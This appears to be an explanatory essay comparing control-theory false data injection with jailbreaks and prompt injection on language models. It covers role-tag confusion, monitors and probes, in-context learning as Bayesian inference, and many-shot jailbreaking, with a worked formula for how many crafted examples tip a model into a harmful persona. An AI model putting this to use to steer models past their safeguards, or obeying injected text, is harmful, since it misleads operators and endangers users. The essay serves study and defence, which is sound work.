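# Adversarial Prompts as False Measurements: What Control Theory Says About Attacks on a Language Model's In-Context Estimate

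## What does it mean to feed an observer false measurements?

Control theory is the branch of engineering that tries to make machines and processes behave as their operators intend. Operators often cannot measure everything they need to know. A glass furnace, for example, may have thermometers in its walls but none in the middle of the melt, so the temperature there has to be calculated. Engineers call the hidden quantity the *state*, the thermometer readings *measurements*, and the procedure that estimates the state from the measurements an *observer*. Anyone who can tamper with the readings can change the estimate. Control engineers have studied this problem since about 2009, when researchers showed how an attacker could mislead a power grid's estimator without setting off its alarms.

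A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces more text. A sensible reply often depends on things the text leaves unstated, such as who is writing and what they want. So we can think of the model as an observer too, with stretches of text as its measurements, and of the prompts that make it misbehave as forged readings. Control theory has theorems about forged readings that could help people defend language models, but they may not apply.

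### One honest reading and one forged one

A room has a heater, a thermometer and a small computer running a Kalman filter, the standard observer for problems like this, which the engineer Rudolf Kálmán described in 1960. The filter alternates between predicting and correcting. From its last estimate and a model of how the room warms and cools, it predicts that the temperature is now 20 degrees. The prediction has a variance (a measure of its likely error) of 4, so its typical error is 2 degrees. The thermometer's noise also has a variance of 4.

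Now the thermometer reads 22. The gap between the reading and the prediction, here 2 degrees, is the *residual*, or *innovation*. Some of that gap is probably the room and some is probably the thermometer, and the filter divides it by means of a factor, the *gain*. Gupta, Sikdar and Chattopadhyay (2020), in *Quickest Bayesian and non-Bayesian detection of false data injection attack*, give the equations for any number of sensors. With a single sensor that reads the state directly, they shrink to this:

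- gain = prediction variance / (prediction variance + sensor variance) = 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5
- new estimate = prediction + gain × residual = 20 + 0.5 × 2 = 21
- new variance = (1 − gain) × prediction variance = 0.5 × 4 = 2

A worse thermometer, with a variance of 12, would have a gain of 0.25 and would move the estimate only to 20.5.

Suppose instead that someone has tampered with the thermometer and it reads 30. The residual is 10 and the estimate jumps to 25, although the room's temperature hasn't changed. The computer acts on this estimate, so it turns off a heater that should be on and the room gets colder, even though the attacker tampered only with the thermometer. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) models this with a controller whose action is a fixed multiple of the estimate, so an error in the estimate changes the action,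 which then changes the real state.

The new variance is 2 in both cases because its formula doesn't include the reading. A forged reading therefore reduces the filter's uncertainty exactly as much as a genuine one. Only the residual can reveal the forgery. Before the reading arrives, the filter predicts a residual variance of 4 + 4 = 8, which gives a typical size of about 2.8 degrees. A residual of 2 degrees is unremarkable and one of 10 is very unusual, but the update formula gives both the same weight, so a separate alarm is needed to flag the larger one.

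Engineers call this kind of attack *false data injection*. Hashemi and colleagues write the forged reading as the true reading plus an added term. An attacker who can read the sensor can replace the true value with any other by choosing the right added term. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) uses the same form and places no limit on the size of the added term. It also treats a corrupted sensor the same as a working sensor on a corrupted communication link, since the same wrong number arrives either way.

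Some attacks leave both the sensor and the link intact. Gupta and colleagues mention an attacker who places a cooler near a temperature sensor. The sensor correctly reports the temperature of the air around it, and the reading is false only as evidence about the room. This sense of "false measurement" carries over best to text, where an attacker usually just writes input and seldom breaks into a system.

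Even accurate measurements may not be enough to work out a system's state. A system is *observable* if its outputs determine its state uniquely. Suppose a car moves at constant speed along a straight road, and its state consists of its position and speed. If the output is the position, two readings a second apart determine both. If the only output is the speedometer reading, no observer can determine the position, because a car at kilometre 5 and a car at kilometre 50, both doing 80, produce identical readings for as long as they drive. False measurements can also make it impossible to determine the state of a system that was observable without them. Fawzi and colleagues prove that no procedure can be sure of recovering the state if two different states could each explain the received data within the number of corrupted sensors that the defender means to tolerate.

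### What a language model receives

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The sequence of tokens it can use at a given moment is its *context*. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every possible next token, then software picks one, adds it to the end, and the process repeats. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a dynamical system whose memory is a sliding window. Once the window is full, each new token displaces the oldest. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern the calculation. These ordinarily don't change during a conversation, so anything the model learns about a particular user has to come through the context.

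Several parties write into that context. The company that runs a service usually opens the context with a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the user often cannot see. The user's messages and the model's own earlier replies follow. If the model works as an agent, meaning that it can use tools to take actions such as opening web pages or running programs, the context also holds whatever the tools return. Special tokens around each passage, called *role tags*, mark its source. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a user tag should mark outside text, possibly hostile, that needs a response. An assistant tag should mark the model's own output, and a tool tag should mark outside material that the model should use but never obey.

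The tags therefore indicate the text's authority as well as its source. System prompts take priority over user messages, which take priority over web pages. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, sets out a *chain of command* for resolving conflicts between instructions.

A model can also learn from its context. If a prompt lists three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word alone, the model will probably supply the French. This is *in-context learning*, which *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) defines as acquiring a new task from a few examples at the time of use. Each worked example is a *shot*. An attacker can craft the examples, and a long enough run of them can steer a model towards behaviour that its developers tried to train out of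 it.

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do what its training or its operator told it to refuse. *Prompt injection* is text from a low-trust source that a model obeys as if it came from a trusted one. The two overlap. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when it impersonates a higher-ranking role, as when a user's message imitates a system prompt, but they note that many jailbreaks don't do this.

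*AgentVisor* (2026), a paper on defending agents, distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker is the user, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants instructions in a page or email that an innocent user's agent later reads. It writes both attacks as a harmless input joined to a hostile addition, which resembles the "true reading plus added term" of Hashemi and colleagues. But a term added to a number can cancel it out, while text added to a context leaves the original text in place. An injected web page, for example, gives the model an extra measurement that contradicts the others without deleting the system prompt.

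### The correspondence

Side by side, the two vocabularies line up like this:

| Control theory | The heated room | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | The true temperature | Who is writing, what they want, which character to play |
| Measurement | A thermometer reading | A stretch of text |
| Estimate | 21 degrees | The situation the model infers |
| Residual | 2 degrees | Surprise at the text |
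| Control action | Heater on or off | The reply, or an action by an agent |
| False data injection | A forged reading of 30 | A jailbreak or an injected instruction |

For some machines, the analogy in the table is almost literal. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots that run on language models, covers false laser range-finder readings that produce "ghost" obstacles and faked voice commands that override the operator. Its threat model includes attacks through any channel that supplies data to the language model. In such a robot, forged sensor readings and forged instructions become input to the same program.

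For a chatbot, some rows fit better than others. Surprise has an exact definition, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model had given to a token. For a Kalman filter, the same definition makes the surprise of a reading, apart from a constant, its squared residual divided by twice the residual's variance. In the heated room that comes to 4/16 = 0.25 for the honest reading and 100/16 = 6.25 for the forged one. Residuals of +10 and −10 move the estimate in opposite directions but have the same surprise, 6.25, because squaring removes the sign. Surprise can therefore replace the residual in an alarm, but it isn't enough by itself to correct an estimate.

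It is harder to say what makes a measurement false in the top row, which concerns the character the model should play. A temperature reading is false if it differs from the room's actual temperature, which exists whether or not anyone estimates it. Who wrote a passage and whether a person who claims to be a nurse is one are facts of the same kind. The character the model should play, however, depends only on what the developer and the operator intended. A prompt that draws a model into the role of a villain is therefore a false measurement only if it conflicts with that intention. If a novelist's publisher has set up the service for writing villains, the same prompt is an accurate measurement.

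A computer in a plant can ordinarily identify which thermometer sent a number by the channel it came in on, but a language model receives all its input through one channel. The British government's cyber-security agency, the NCSC, made this point in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by making the database treat a piece of input as data and never as a command. Inside a language model, according to the NCSC, "there is only ever 'next token'", so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Role tags label the source of each passage, but the labels are themselves tokens in the stream, and they work only to the extent that training makes the model follow them.

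### The model and the monitor

In this field, "observer" is used for two different things that are easily confused. The model is an observer of its situation because it reads text and, on this view, infers who is speaking and what they want. A *monitor* is a separate system that observes the model. It reads the model's inputs, outputs or *activations* (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text) and estimates what condition the model is in. The heated room has both kinds of observer. The Kalman filter estimates the temperature, and an alarm uses the residuals to estimate whether someone is feeding the filter false measurements.

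*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) divides existing jailbreak detectors into those that examine internal signals, such as activations, and those that use only the prompt and the response. A common tool for examining internal signals is a *probe*, a simple classifier that identifies one property from the activations. The probe in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) estimates which role the model has assigned to a passage. The researchers presented each of 700 web documents under different role tags, so that the probe would have to learn how a role affects the activations and could not rely on the topic. They then applied the probe to the untrusted part of a prompt to measure how strongly the model represented that part as coming from the system. The probe therefore estimates the model's own estimate of who wrote the text.

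Liu and colleagues prove that language models of the usual design are observable under certain conditions, meaning that an outsider can recover the model's internal state from its output. This theorem is about a monitor watching the model, and it has no bearing on whether the model can work out its user's intentions. The proof relies on the model's sliding window. Suppose the window holds four tokens. After the model has produced one token, an outsider who reads the output knows one of the four. After four tokens, the outsider has read everything in the window, which determines what the model computes next. To recover the starting point as well, the outsider needs the original context to be part of the visible output. A hidden system prompt prevents this, because several different internal histories can produce the same visible words.

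The proof is sound for models that choose each token deterministically, but it is weaker in practice than it looks. Current context windows run to many thousands of tokens, few replies are long enough to fill one, and most commercial services have a hidden system prompt. A user of such a service is like someone trying to locate the car from its speedometer, although the company that runs the service can read the whole context.

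### A hypothesis, mostly in pieces

Few papers state the correspondence in full. *Filtering Beats Fine-Tuning* (Kiruluta, 2026) gives the most complete account of the estimation half, but it does not include an attacker. Kiruluta treats each token as a noisy measurement of a hidden task and uses a Kalman filter to turn the tokens into an estimate with a shrinking variance. The mathematics assumes Gaussian noise and a linear approximation to the model, and Kiruluta concedes that real transformers (the design behind nearly all current language models) may not fit those assumptions. The theory also does not assume that a transformer carries out these updates internally. In the one experiment with a language model, Kiruluta ran a Kalman filter on top of a frozen transformer and saw the uncertainty shrink after a few tokens. Kalman filters normally behave this way, so the result does not show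 what the transformer does without one.

Other work addresses single rows of the table. *From Gradients to Riccati Geometry* (2026) proposes using residuals to correct a model's activations and compares this to an observer. *Sailing Towards Zero-Shot State Estimation using Foundation Models Combined with a UKF* (2025) describes a transformer, built by Busetto and colleagues, that estimates a system's state from its past control inputs and sensor readings. This transformer is clearly an observer, but its makers trained it to be one on recorded trajectories, and a model trained to continue text received no such training.

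Nosrati and colleagues surveyed research combining control theory and language models and found it fragmented, with no common framework. In much of the work they cover, the language model is the plant, meaning the system under control, rather than the observer, and the prompt is a control input rather than a measurement. A jailbreak is then an unauthorised control input, and the model need not hold any estimate for it to corrupt. The same prompt can be described either way, but the choice affects the defence, which is better evidence if the prompt is a false measurement and restricted access to the input if it is an unauthorised control input.

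The observer picture claims that text acts on a model as evidence, which experiments can test. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) builds on this claim and models each additional example in a prompt as adding evidence for one hypothesis over another. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) tests the claim by checking whether a model that learns from its context is accumulating evidence about a hidden structure or only copying patterns from recent tokens. If it is only copying, there may be no estimate for false measurements to change.

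## Does a language model estimate a hidden state from its context?

A program can continue a text well without estimating anything, for instance by looking up what usually follows the last few words. To count as an observer, a language model needs something inside it that tracks the hidden state, changes as new text arrives and affects what the model writes next. Ideally, those changes follow Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence (the *prior*) by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. The rescaled probabilities are the *posterior*. For a linear system with Gaussian noise, following Bayes' rule amounts to running a Kalman filter.

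Researchers have good evidence that, on simple artificial sequences, language models do something like estimating a hidden state from context, and that many do it badly on tasks closer to a conversation.

### In-context learning as inference

The standard argument in favour comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Training documents hang together: a short biography, for example, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that can work out what kind of document it is reading will predict the next word better. Xie and colleagues call the hidden kind of document a *concept* and write the model's prediction as

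p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The prediction is an average over all concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt. Suppose the prompt says that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". Concepts that pair names with nationalities get most of the weight, so the most likely next word is "Polish".

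Each example multiplies each concept's weight by the example's probability under that concept. After n examples, a wrong concept's likelihood relative to the right one's is exp(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If every example is twice as probable under the right concept, r is −0.69, and a wrong concept that started with equal weight has about a thousandth of the right one's weight after ten examples. But prompts don't look like training documents, since no ordinary biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction still becomes optimal as examples accumulate, provided that each example carries more information about the concept than these jumps destroy.

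The proof assumes that the model has fitted its training distribution perfectly and that the right concept is among those it was trained on. It also assumes that the training documents come from *hidden Markov models*, processes that move at random between hidden states and emit a visible symbol at each step. The proof therefore describes a perfect predictor of a simplified kind of text, and we need experiments to find out how close real models come to it.

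In one respect, a language model's updates resemble an observer's corrections. In *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025) inserted extra labelled examples into fixed prompts and measured how far each one shifted the model towards a "positive" or a "negative" answer. On all four datasets, the model tended to shift further towards the new label when it had assigned that label a lower probability. This is roughly how a Kalman filter works, where a larger residual produces a larger correction. Surprise has no sign, so Tan and colleagues took the sign from the label. They also found a bias away from recently seen labels, which a Bayesian observer wouldn't have.

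### Whether a transformer can run a filter

Goel and Bartlett (2023) proved in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* that a transformer can approximate a Kalman filter to any desired accuracy for every observable linear system. Their construction has two steps.

The first concerns *attention*, in which a transformer takes a weighted average of earlier inputs. Goel and Bartlett show that attention can exactly reproduce a Nadaraya–Watson smoother, a statistical method that averages data points, giving more weight to those near a chosen point.

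The second step makes the smoother approximate the Kalman filter. The transformer receives its last few state estimates and the measurements that came with them. For each pair, it computes the estimate that a Kalman filter would produce next, then takes a weighted average of the results. Each weight is proportional to exp(−β × d²), where d is the result's distance from the newest result and β is a number the designer chooses. When β is large, the average is almost exactly the newest Kalman update, because distant results get almost no weight and nearby ones barely shift the average. Every step adds a small error, but a stable filter shrinks earlier errors, so the total stays below a fixed limit however long the filter runs. In the paper's formula, halving that limit requires a β four times as large.

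Goel and Bartlett set the weights by hand, with the system's equations already built in, and left open what a transformer would learn from data. In *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, Akram and Vikalo (2024) trained a transformer with the design of GPT-2, an early language model, on simulated measurements from randomly drawn linear systems, so that it had to learn filtering in general instead of memorising one system. The hidden state had eight dimensions, and the context held up to 40 measurements. When the prompt included the system's equations and noise levels, the transformer's predictions approached the Kalman filter's as the measurements accumulated.

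Akram and Vikalo then withheld information from the transformer but not from the Kalman filter. Without the noise levels, the transformer did almost as well as before. When they also withheld the matrix that describes how the state moves, it fell back to behaving like stochastic gradient descent, a simple regression method that ignores the movement. With a two-dimensional state, the same design came close to the fully informed Kalman filter even without any of this information. In tests on nonlinear systems, small transformers resembled regression and larger ones resembled filters. Being an observer seems to be a matter of degree, and a transformer can stop being one when the state gets too complicated for it.

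### Belief states in the activations

Akram and Vikalo's transformer learned to filter because it was trained only on filtering. A language model learns to predict the next token, and it needs to estimate a hidden state only if the estimate improves its predictions.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on hidden Markov models and looked for *belief states* in the activations. A belief state is an observer's posterior over the hidden states, updated after each observation. In one of the paper's examples, a process endlessly repeats a 0, a 1, and then a random 0 or 1. The observer knows this pattern but not the current position, so each position starts with a probability of 1/3. If the first digit is a 1, it came either from the fixed 1 or, half as probably, from the random slot. The next digit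 is therefore random with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the second digit is also a 1, the next must be 0.

The researchers found the belief states in the transformer's activations. For one process with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted, and a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional activations reproduced it. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input, the map placed every point at the centre.

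The transformers also kept information that wasn't needed to predict the next token. In the digit example, the chance of a 0 is one half both before any digits arrive and after "10", but after "10" the observer knows that the next digit isn't the random one. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process in which many different belief states give the same next-token prediction. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. For distances between next-token predictions, the R² was 0.31.

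Those transformers were tiny and had trained on the same process they were tracking. By September 2026, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had extended the result to ordinary language models. The study tested six open models, with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, on sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Each language model had to infer both which process was producing the letters and which state that process was in. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief state with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

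Balcells and colleagues also edited the activations at the last ten positions to encode a different belief state. The models' predictions changed to match what the new belief state implied, while inserting a random belief state had no such effect. This is the best evidence so far that a language model contains an estimate and uses it. However, the researchers chose processes that the models predicted well, and they could not establish whether the edited beliefs affected anything beyond the next letter.

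A language model may instead predict from only the most recent symbols, without estimating a hidden state. The model that Balcells and colleagues examined most closely was typically about as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, compared 12 language models with several known algorithms on 75 settings of a hidden Markov model. The models approached the best possible predictions as the context grew, but no single algorithm matched them everywhere. The algorithms that remained plausible included one that updates a belief state and two that use only a window of recent symbols. A small transformer that Dai and colleagues trained on a single process was almost exactly a window predictor. They also found information in early layers that later layers bypassed, so a probe can succeed on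 a quantity that the model never uses. The editing experiments resolve this last concern, at least for the processes tested.

Different posteriors can produce the same predictions, so good predictions don't settle whether a model estimates a hidden state either. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, address this by having a model continue a sequence many times and calculating the hidden quantity from each completed sequence. When they gave 32 flips with 5 heads to a transformer trained on biased coin flips, the distribution of the calculated values closely matched the posterior from Bayes' rule.

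### Where the updating goes wrong

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) reports worse results for general-purpose models asked to continue sequences. Suppose a prompt contains 50 flips of a biased coin and the model then invents more. Its prediction for flip 51 and its average prediction for flip 100 should agree, since the invented flips contain no information about the coin. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*, and every Bayesian observer of such data has it.

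The models included Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most passed when they had generated only 25 coin flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations became more frequent at 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on written records of patients' symptoms and illnesses. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. That is fair if they mean exact Bayesian inference, but these models are now old, and small errors accumulate over a long sequence. The models' own output shifted their estimates, which is more worrying for the observer picture.

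In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) found a different failure when GPT-4o played Twenty Questions. It regularly proposed answers that contradicted earlier replies and became too confident too soon, and both problems grew worse as the game went on. Their method has the model check each candidate answer against every earlier reply, discards the candidates that contradict one, and picks the most informative next question. On average across models, this raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points over simply asking the model for questions. The same model does the checking, so it evidently could use each reply on its own but had trouble combining them.

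The order of evidence can also distort a model's estimate. Bayes' rule multiplies the contributions of independent pieces of evidence, so their order shouldn't matter. In the simulated trials of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), conviction rates dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, even when the prompt told the models to apply Bayes' rule. An attacker could exploit this by choosing the order of true statements.

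Newer models can do much better if they can work through the problem first. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested models on Twenty Questions and on an invented world of proteins, where the correct posterior is known. Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, computed the posteriors exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could run code, they also approximated posteriors that have no exact formula. But these models were given a prior and an explicit estimation problem, whereas a stranger's message comes with no prior and no instruction to estimate the stranger's motives.

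The closest test of whether a language model estimates what a user wants is the flight-booking task in Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. A simulated user has fixed, hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant at close to the chance rate of one in three. Fine-tuning on the users' true choices raised agreement to 69%, and fine-tuning on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations raised it to 84%. Probes found estimates of the preferences in both fine-tuned versions but not in the original. Copying the estimates from the better version into the weaker one improved the weaker one's recommendations.

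So this model had little usable estimate of its user's wishes until someone trained it to form one. Larger and newer models may well learn to do this in ordinary training, but the results on letter sequences can't show that they do.

False measurements can move an estimate even when it isn't optimal, so we can still describe a language model as an observer despite these failures. But theorems about attacks on a Kalman filter depend on the filter's update rule and noise model, and nobody can write down either for a language model reading a conversation.

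### Three candidates for the hidden state

Even if a language model were a perfect estimator, we would still need to know what it estimates. There are at least three candidates, and they differ in whether the estimate can be wrong.

One hidden state is the source of a passage. Nothing the model computes can change who wrote the passage, so if the model attributes text from a web page to the operator, its estimate is false. Researchers who assemble the context know where each passage came from, so they can check a role probe's output against the true source.

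Another hidden state is the user's intent. It is also a fact outside the model, since a chatbot's guess that someone is writing a thriller doesn't make it true. But intent is harder to check. Tsvilodub and colleagues could score their models because they had assigned the preferences themselves, whereas real users may have vague intentions or change their minds halfway through.

According to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, a model learns a space of concepts in training and the prompt evokes some of them. If a persona, meaning the character the model plays, is one of these concepts or a mixture of them, then the character in play is just the one the context has given the most weight, and it changes when that weighting changes. The model can't be wrong about which character it is playing in the way it can be wrong about which one its developer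 intended.

Xie and colleagues' formula treats a prompt as evidence about the kind of document it belongs to. An attacker might fill a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers dangerous questions. A perfect Bayesian would correctly infer from them that the document is one in which an assistant answers dangerous questions. The prompt is false about its source, since the model never wrote the replies attributed to it. The law that *Belief Dynamics* fits to the effect of many examples could therefore hold whether or not the examples are false about anything.

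This limits the comparison with a power grid. Forged readings can make a grid's control room display the wrong voltages, but the real voltages don't change until someone acts on the display. Until then, an engineer with a trustworthy voltmeter can detect the error. With a persona there is no such error to detect, because changing the model's estimate also changes the persona, as if the forged reading of 30 degrees had heated the room to 30. The model's next replies come from the new persona and join the context as further evidence for it, and Falck and colleagues' coin-flip experiments suggest that a model's own output can shift its predictions.

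Repairing a persona also differs from correcting an estimate. Fawzi and colleagues ask when a defender can recover the true state from partly corrupted data, which makes sense when the state is who wrote a passage or what a user wants. A persona has no true value to recover, so the defender has to supply a target, such as the operator's description of how the model should behave, and push the model back towards it. Control engineers call the target a *set point* and the task *regulation*. For example, when an open window cools a room, a thermostat measures the temperature correctly and turns on the heating to bring the room back to the set point.

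## How many crafted examples does it take to change a model's behaviour?

If a model treats each invented exchange in a prompt as evidence about the character it is playing, a few exchanges should have little effect, but enough of them should outweigh its training. Researchers have measured roughly how many it takes. For small models answering yes-or-no questions, a formula with four fitted parameters predicts that number surprisingly well.

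### Many-shot jailbreaking

Attackers once had room for only a handful of examples. During 2023, the context windows of publicly available models grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to as many as 10 million. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that uses the extra space for up to hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, followed by a new request.

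Five examples had no effect on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. On yes-or-no questions about malign traits such as psychopathy, around 128 examples were enough for all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Those models are now obsolete, but later researchers have found the same pattern in newer ones.

Anil and colleagues measured the model's surprise (minus the log-probability) at a harmful reply. After n examples, the average surprise followed a power law:

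surprise = C × n^(−s) + F

Here C sets the starting level, s is the speed of learning and F is a floor. If s is 0.5 and F is zero, every fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the surprise. Harmless tasks, such as trivia questions, followed the same kind of law, so the attack probably relies on the model's ordinary ability to learn from examples, which developers want to keep. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster, so they needed fewer examples.

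The variety of the examples mattered too. When the final request involved deception, examples only about discrimination failed, while examples from every topic except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. We would expect this from an observer weighing hypotheses, because examples on a single topic also fit an assistant that misbehaves only on that topic, so examples on many topics are better evidence that the assistant will answer anything.

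### A formula for the tipping point

The power law describes the curve without explaining it. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (November 2025, revised March 2026), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues derive a curve from Bayes' rule and some simplifying assumptions.

They compare the hypothesis that the model is playing a target persona with the hypothesis that it isn't. The *log-odds*, L, is the logarithm of the first hypothesis's probability divided by the second's, so L = 0 means even odds. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so L is the starting log-odds plus the evidence from the examples. The probability of the target persona is 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

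To measure the evidence, Bigelow and colleagues assume that each answer in the prompt that conflicts with a hypothesis lowers its log-likelihood by a fixed amount. In an attack, every example fits the target persona, so only the other hypothesis's log-likelihood falls, and the evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples. Real models learn more slowly than that, so the formula gives later examples less weight by making the nth example's contribution proportional to n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. N examples then contribute approximately γN^(1−α) in total. This weighting is based on power laws that researchers had already observed, not on Bayes' rule, which would weigh independent examples equally.

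The formula also covers *activation steering*, a way to change a model's behaviour by editing its activations as it runs. Researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. They then add a multiple, m, of the resulting vector to the activations at one layer. If the model represents the persona linearly, meaning that a weighted sum of activations gives its log-odds, this shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, am, whatever the prompt contains. Because the shift doesn't depend on the text, Bigelow and colleagues treat it as a change in the prior odds. The full formula is

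L = am + b + γN^(1−α)

where:

- N is the number of examples, or shots, in the prompt
- m is the strength of the steering, which can be negative
- a is the change in log-odds per unit of steering
- b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples
- γ is the overall weight of the evidence
- α is the rate at which later examples lose weight

The tipping point, N*, is the number of examples that makes the odds even. Setting L to zero and solving for N gives

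N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

as long as am + b is negative. If it is positive, the target persona is already the likelier one before the first example.

As an illustration with invented numbers, let b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, with no steering. Then L = −6 + √N:

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of the target persona |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 9 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 81 | 3 | 0.95 |

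The first example adds 1 to the log-odds and the 36th adds only 0.08. But the 36th raises the probability of the bad behaviour by about two percentage points, while the first raises it by less than half a point, because the same change in log-odds changes the probability most near even odds. Behaviour can therefore change quickly even as evidence accumulates more slowly. A developer who tested this model with nine examples would see the bad behaviour one time in twenty and might wrongly conclude that a few dozen more examples would be harmless.

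Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers the tipping point from 36 examples to 16, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64.

### How well the formula predicts behaviour

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. For each persona, they had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would make a given statement. The persona's answer was "yes" to half and "no" to the other half, so a model couldn't match the persona by always agreeing. Each prompt contained up to 128 answered questions, followed by a new one. The researchers ran 100 random prompts at each combination of length and steering strength, and recorded the probability the model gave to the persona's answer.

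They fitted a, b, γ and α to part of the data and predicted the rest. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and actual values averaged 0.98 for behaviour, where 1 is perfect, and was 0.97 for tipping points. Two other models of similar size had correlations of 0.98 for behaviour and 0.91 for tipping points (Qwen 2.5 7B), and 0.97 for both (Gemma 2 9B).

These figures are impressive, but the test was fairly easy. The held-out data came from steering strengths excluded from the fit, so the formula only had to interpolate between strengths used in the fit. The test didn't check whether a formula fitted to short prompts predicts the effect of much longer ones, or whether one fitted to one persona works for another. The formula also predicts averages over many prompts, while an attacker cares whether a particular prompt works.

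The main experiments used only two hypotheses, small models and one method of building steering vectors. The 2026 revision also reports a correlation of 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which began to match the personas after only a few examples, and 0.96 for a task with three possible labels. The formula failed beyond a certain steering strength, where the models' answers drifted towards chance even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect on one further model, Phi-4-mini.

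Giving a yes-or-no answer is also very different from writing a page of harmful instructions. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) comes closer to real attacks by predicting how often jailbreaks succeed. Its formula has the same S-shaped curve, and several features of the context each add a weighted term to the log-odds of success. After fitting the weights on some configurations, the researchers predicted success rates on others with an average error of about 3 percentage points. The error was slightly larger for attacks that used images than for those that used text.

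### Other routes to the same curve

Two earlier papers treat prompts as accumulating evidence, but without a discount for later examples. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, start from the same Bayesian picture as Xie and colleagues, with tasks in place of concepts. Their formula amounts to

log-odds after n examples = starting log-odds + e × n × log(p₁/p₂)

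where p₁ is the probability of an example under the task it comes from, p₂ is its probability under the other tasks, and e measures how efficiently the model learns. This is the formula of Bigelow and colleagues with α set to zero and no steering.

Arora and colleagues compared this Bayesian law with two power laws and a logistic curve. On small transformers they had trained, they fitted each law to the first 5% of the learning curve and predicted the rest. The Bayesian law did best, with an error of 0.049 as a fraction of the average probability, against 0.062 for the next best. They also fitted the laws to the whole curve for seven real models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. There, average errors ranged only from 0.160 to 0.168, and the logistic curve, which they hadn't derived from Bayes' rule, had the lowest. They therefore don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.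 The same caution applies to the correlations Bigelow and colleagues reported, since many S-shaped curves would fit similar data.

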